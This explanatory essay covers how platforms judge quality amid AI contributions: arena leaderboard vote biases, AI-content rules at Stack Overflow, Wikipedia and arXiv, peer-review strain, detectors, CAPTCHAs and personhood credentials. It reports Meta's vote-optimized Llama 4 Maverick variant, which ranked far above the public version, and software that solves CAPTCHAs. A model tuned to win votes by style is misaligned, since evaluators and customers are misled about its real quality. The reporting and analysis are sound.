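A model that wins 64% of its votes against another is about 100 points ahead of it. The site chooses the scores that best fit all the votes, so it can rank two models that voters have never compared directly. But the scores are only relative, and an answer can win a vote even when both answers are wrong.

Votes can reflect the quality of answers when people are able to check them. In 2024, Wei-Lin Chiang and colleagues, who run the site, asked graduate students to judge a sample of its comparisons and look up facts where necessary. Users agreed with the students 72% to 83% of the time, and the students agreed with each other 79% to 90%. The models dated from 2023, though, and a graduate student could check most of their answers in a few minutes.

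When voters can't check an answer, they have to judge it by what they can see, such as its length and grammar. In 2023, Minghao Wu and Alham Fikri Aji gave judges answers with deliberate faults. The judges rated answers with factual errors more highly than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

The Arena's researchers found a similar pattern in 2024, when they added each answer's length, headings, lists and bold type to the ranking formula. Length had the largest effect. After they adjusted for style, some small models that wrote long, heavily formatted answers fell in the ranking, and models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The adjustment can overcorrect, because some answers are longer for a good reason.

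A company can also tune a model to win votes. In April 2025, Meta announced that a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model had ranked second. That version was experimental and "optimized for conversationality", and the public version later ranked 32nd. The two may have differed in more than style, but a customer who chose Maverick for its ranking would have received a different version from the one that ranked second.

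A ranking site could test its voters by mixing in questions with known answers, just as an auditor can plant errors to test experts. The site could then stop publishing rankings for subjects where voters often prefer a wrong answer.

### What the rules say about AI contributions

Sites that depend on volunteers have mostly responded by restricting AI contributions.

| Site | Rule | Stated reason |
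|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | No AI-generated answers, even reworded ones (since December 2022) | The answers look good but are often wrong, and volunteers could not keep up with checking them |
| English Wikipedia | No AI-generated or AI-rewritten article text, except for basic copy-editing and translation under certain conditions (since March 2026) | Such text often breaks the site's core policies, which include backing claims with reliable sources |
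| arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review | Authors must report significant use of AI and take full responsibility for the paper. Since October 2025, the computer science section has accepted survey articles and opinion papers only after peer review elsewhere | AI has made such papers quick to write, and they took up too much of the volunteer moderators' time |

Evidence from the time supports Stack Overflow's reason, which was that ChatGPT's answers were often wrong and the errors were hard to spot. Samia Kabir and colleagues found that 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 Stack Overflow questions contained incorrect information. The 12 programmers they tested overlooked the errors 39% of the time. Current models make far fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are still hard to catch because reviewers have to read more good answers to find each bad one.

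Peer review is under similar pressure. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference, received about 7,300 papers for 2024 and about 19,500 for 2026. AI tools may have contributed to the increase, but the field has also grown. Some reviewers have also handed their work to AI. Pangram, which sells AI detection software, estimated that 21% of the 2026 reviews were written entirely by AI.

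Human review was already an imperfect check. In a study published in 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues planted nine major errors in a paper and sent it to reviewers for a medical journal, who found 2.6 of them on average. In 2021, the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, and they made different acceptance decisions on 23% of them. A journal that replaces some of this work with software should therefore compare the software with what reviewers actually catch.

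### Bans, disclosure, limits and evidence

A ban saves work only if moderators can recognize AI text. Suppose AI wrote 500 of 10,000 answers, and a detector flags 90% of these but also 2% of the human ones. That makes 450 AI answers and 190 human ones, so about 30% of the flagged answers were written by people. In 2023, Stack Overflow's owner told moderators to stop relying on detectors, partly because of such false positives, and many of them went on strike. English Wikipedia lets administrators quickly delete pages with unmistakable signs of unchecked AI use, such as references that don't exist, but this rule misses AI text from contributors who check it carefully.

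Disclosure takes fewer resources and involves no accusations. It can help reviewers decide where to look first, but they still have the same amount of work. It also depends on contributors being honest, and they have a reason to stay silent if reviewers treat AI-assisted work more harshly.

Submission limits reduce the reviewing work. One person reading one manuscript per working day would need about three years to get through the 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI published in October. A limit makes contributors choose their best work, and X's version rewards those who choose well. But a fixed limit also turns away good work, and a limit based on ratings repeats the raters' mistakes.

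Requiring evidence would go furthest towards replacing the human judge, because software can do part of the checking no matter who wrote the contribution. Stack Overflow could require code to come with a test that the site runs. Wikipedia could require a quotation for each new claim and confirm that it appears in the cited source. A journal could ask for a formal proof, or for data and code that reproduce the results. People would then judge only what the software can't, such as whether the test covers the question or the quotation represents the source fairly. But a site that required such evidence for everything would lose much useful work that has none, including most history and many good explanations.

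The best combination is probably a limit for everyone, with a higher limit for contributors who supply evidence. But any limit per person fails if one person can open a thousand accounts.

### Proving that a contributor is a person

For two decades, websites have tried to keep out automated accounts with *CAPTCHAs*, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for computers. Computers are now often better at them. In 2023, Andrew Searles and colleagues asked 1,400 people to solve 14,000 puzzles and compared the results with published attacks by software. People took 9 to 15 seconds to read distorted text and got it right 50% to 84% of the time, while software took less than a second and was right almost every time. In 2024, Andreas Plesner and colleagues at ETH Zurich built a program that passed Google's picture puzzles, such as finding all the traffic lights, in every attempt. Many sites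 now rely more on signals such as browsing history and mouse movements, so they have to watch their visitors more closely.

*Personhood credentials* would replace the puzzle with a digital certificate. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues described the idea in 2024. It works in three steps:

1. An issuer, such as a government office, confirms that someone is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials. It might check a passport or scan an iris.
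2. The person's phone stores the credential with a secret key that the issuer never sees.
3. When the person joins a website, the phone proves that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. It also creates a pseudonym that works only on that site.

A person always gets the same pseudonym on a given site, so someone banned there can't return under a new name. The pseudonyms on two sites have no visible connection, so the sites can't combine their records, even with the issuer's help.

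Privacy critics object that this protection depends on the issuer and the phone's maker building the system as promised. The issuer still has to see a document or a body part, and nobody can replace a stolen iris scan. In March 2024, Spain's data protection agency acted on this concern by ordering Worldcoin, which issued such credentials after scanning people's eyes, to stop collecting data there. If most websites required a credential, a government that controlled the issuer could also shut a critic out of public debate by refusing to issue one.

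Others would be shut out unintentionally. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity, and many more have no suitable phone. Several issuers with different requirements would help, but one person could then collect a credential from each, which would weaken the limit of one account per person.

A credential also can't show who wrote a contribution. Its owner can paste in an AI system's answer, or sell the credential to someone who runs automated accounts.

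The main limit of a credential is that it doesn't show whether its owner has good judgement. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a particular note as unhelpful. X had been showing the note, but it lost its helpful status after about a day. Every subscriber who followed the request could have been a real person with one account. According to The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match*, research on X's system has found that hostile raters can suppress chosen notes even if they make up only 5% to 20% of raters.

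X tests new contributors by having them rate notes before they write any, but it scores those ratings by whether they match the eventual consensus, which rewards people for agreeing with other raters. A site that wants sound judges could instead mix in contributions that experts have already checked for accuracy, and give more weight to people who rate those correctly. A credential would make the test harder to cheat, because someone who failed could not start again with a new account.
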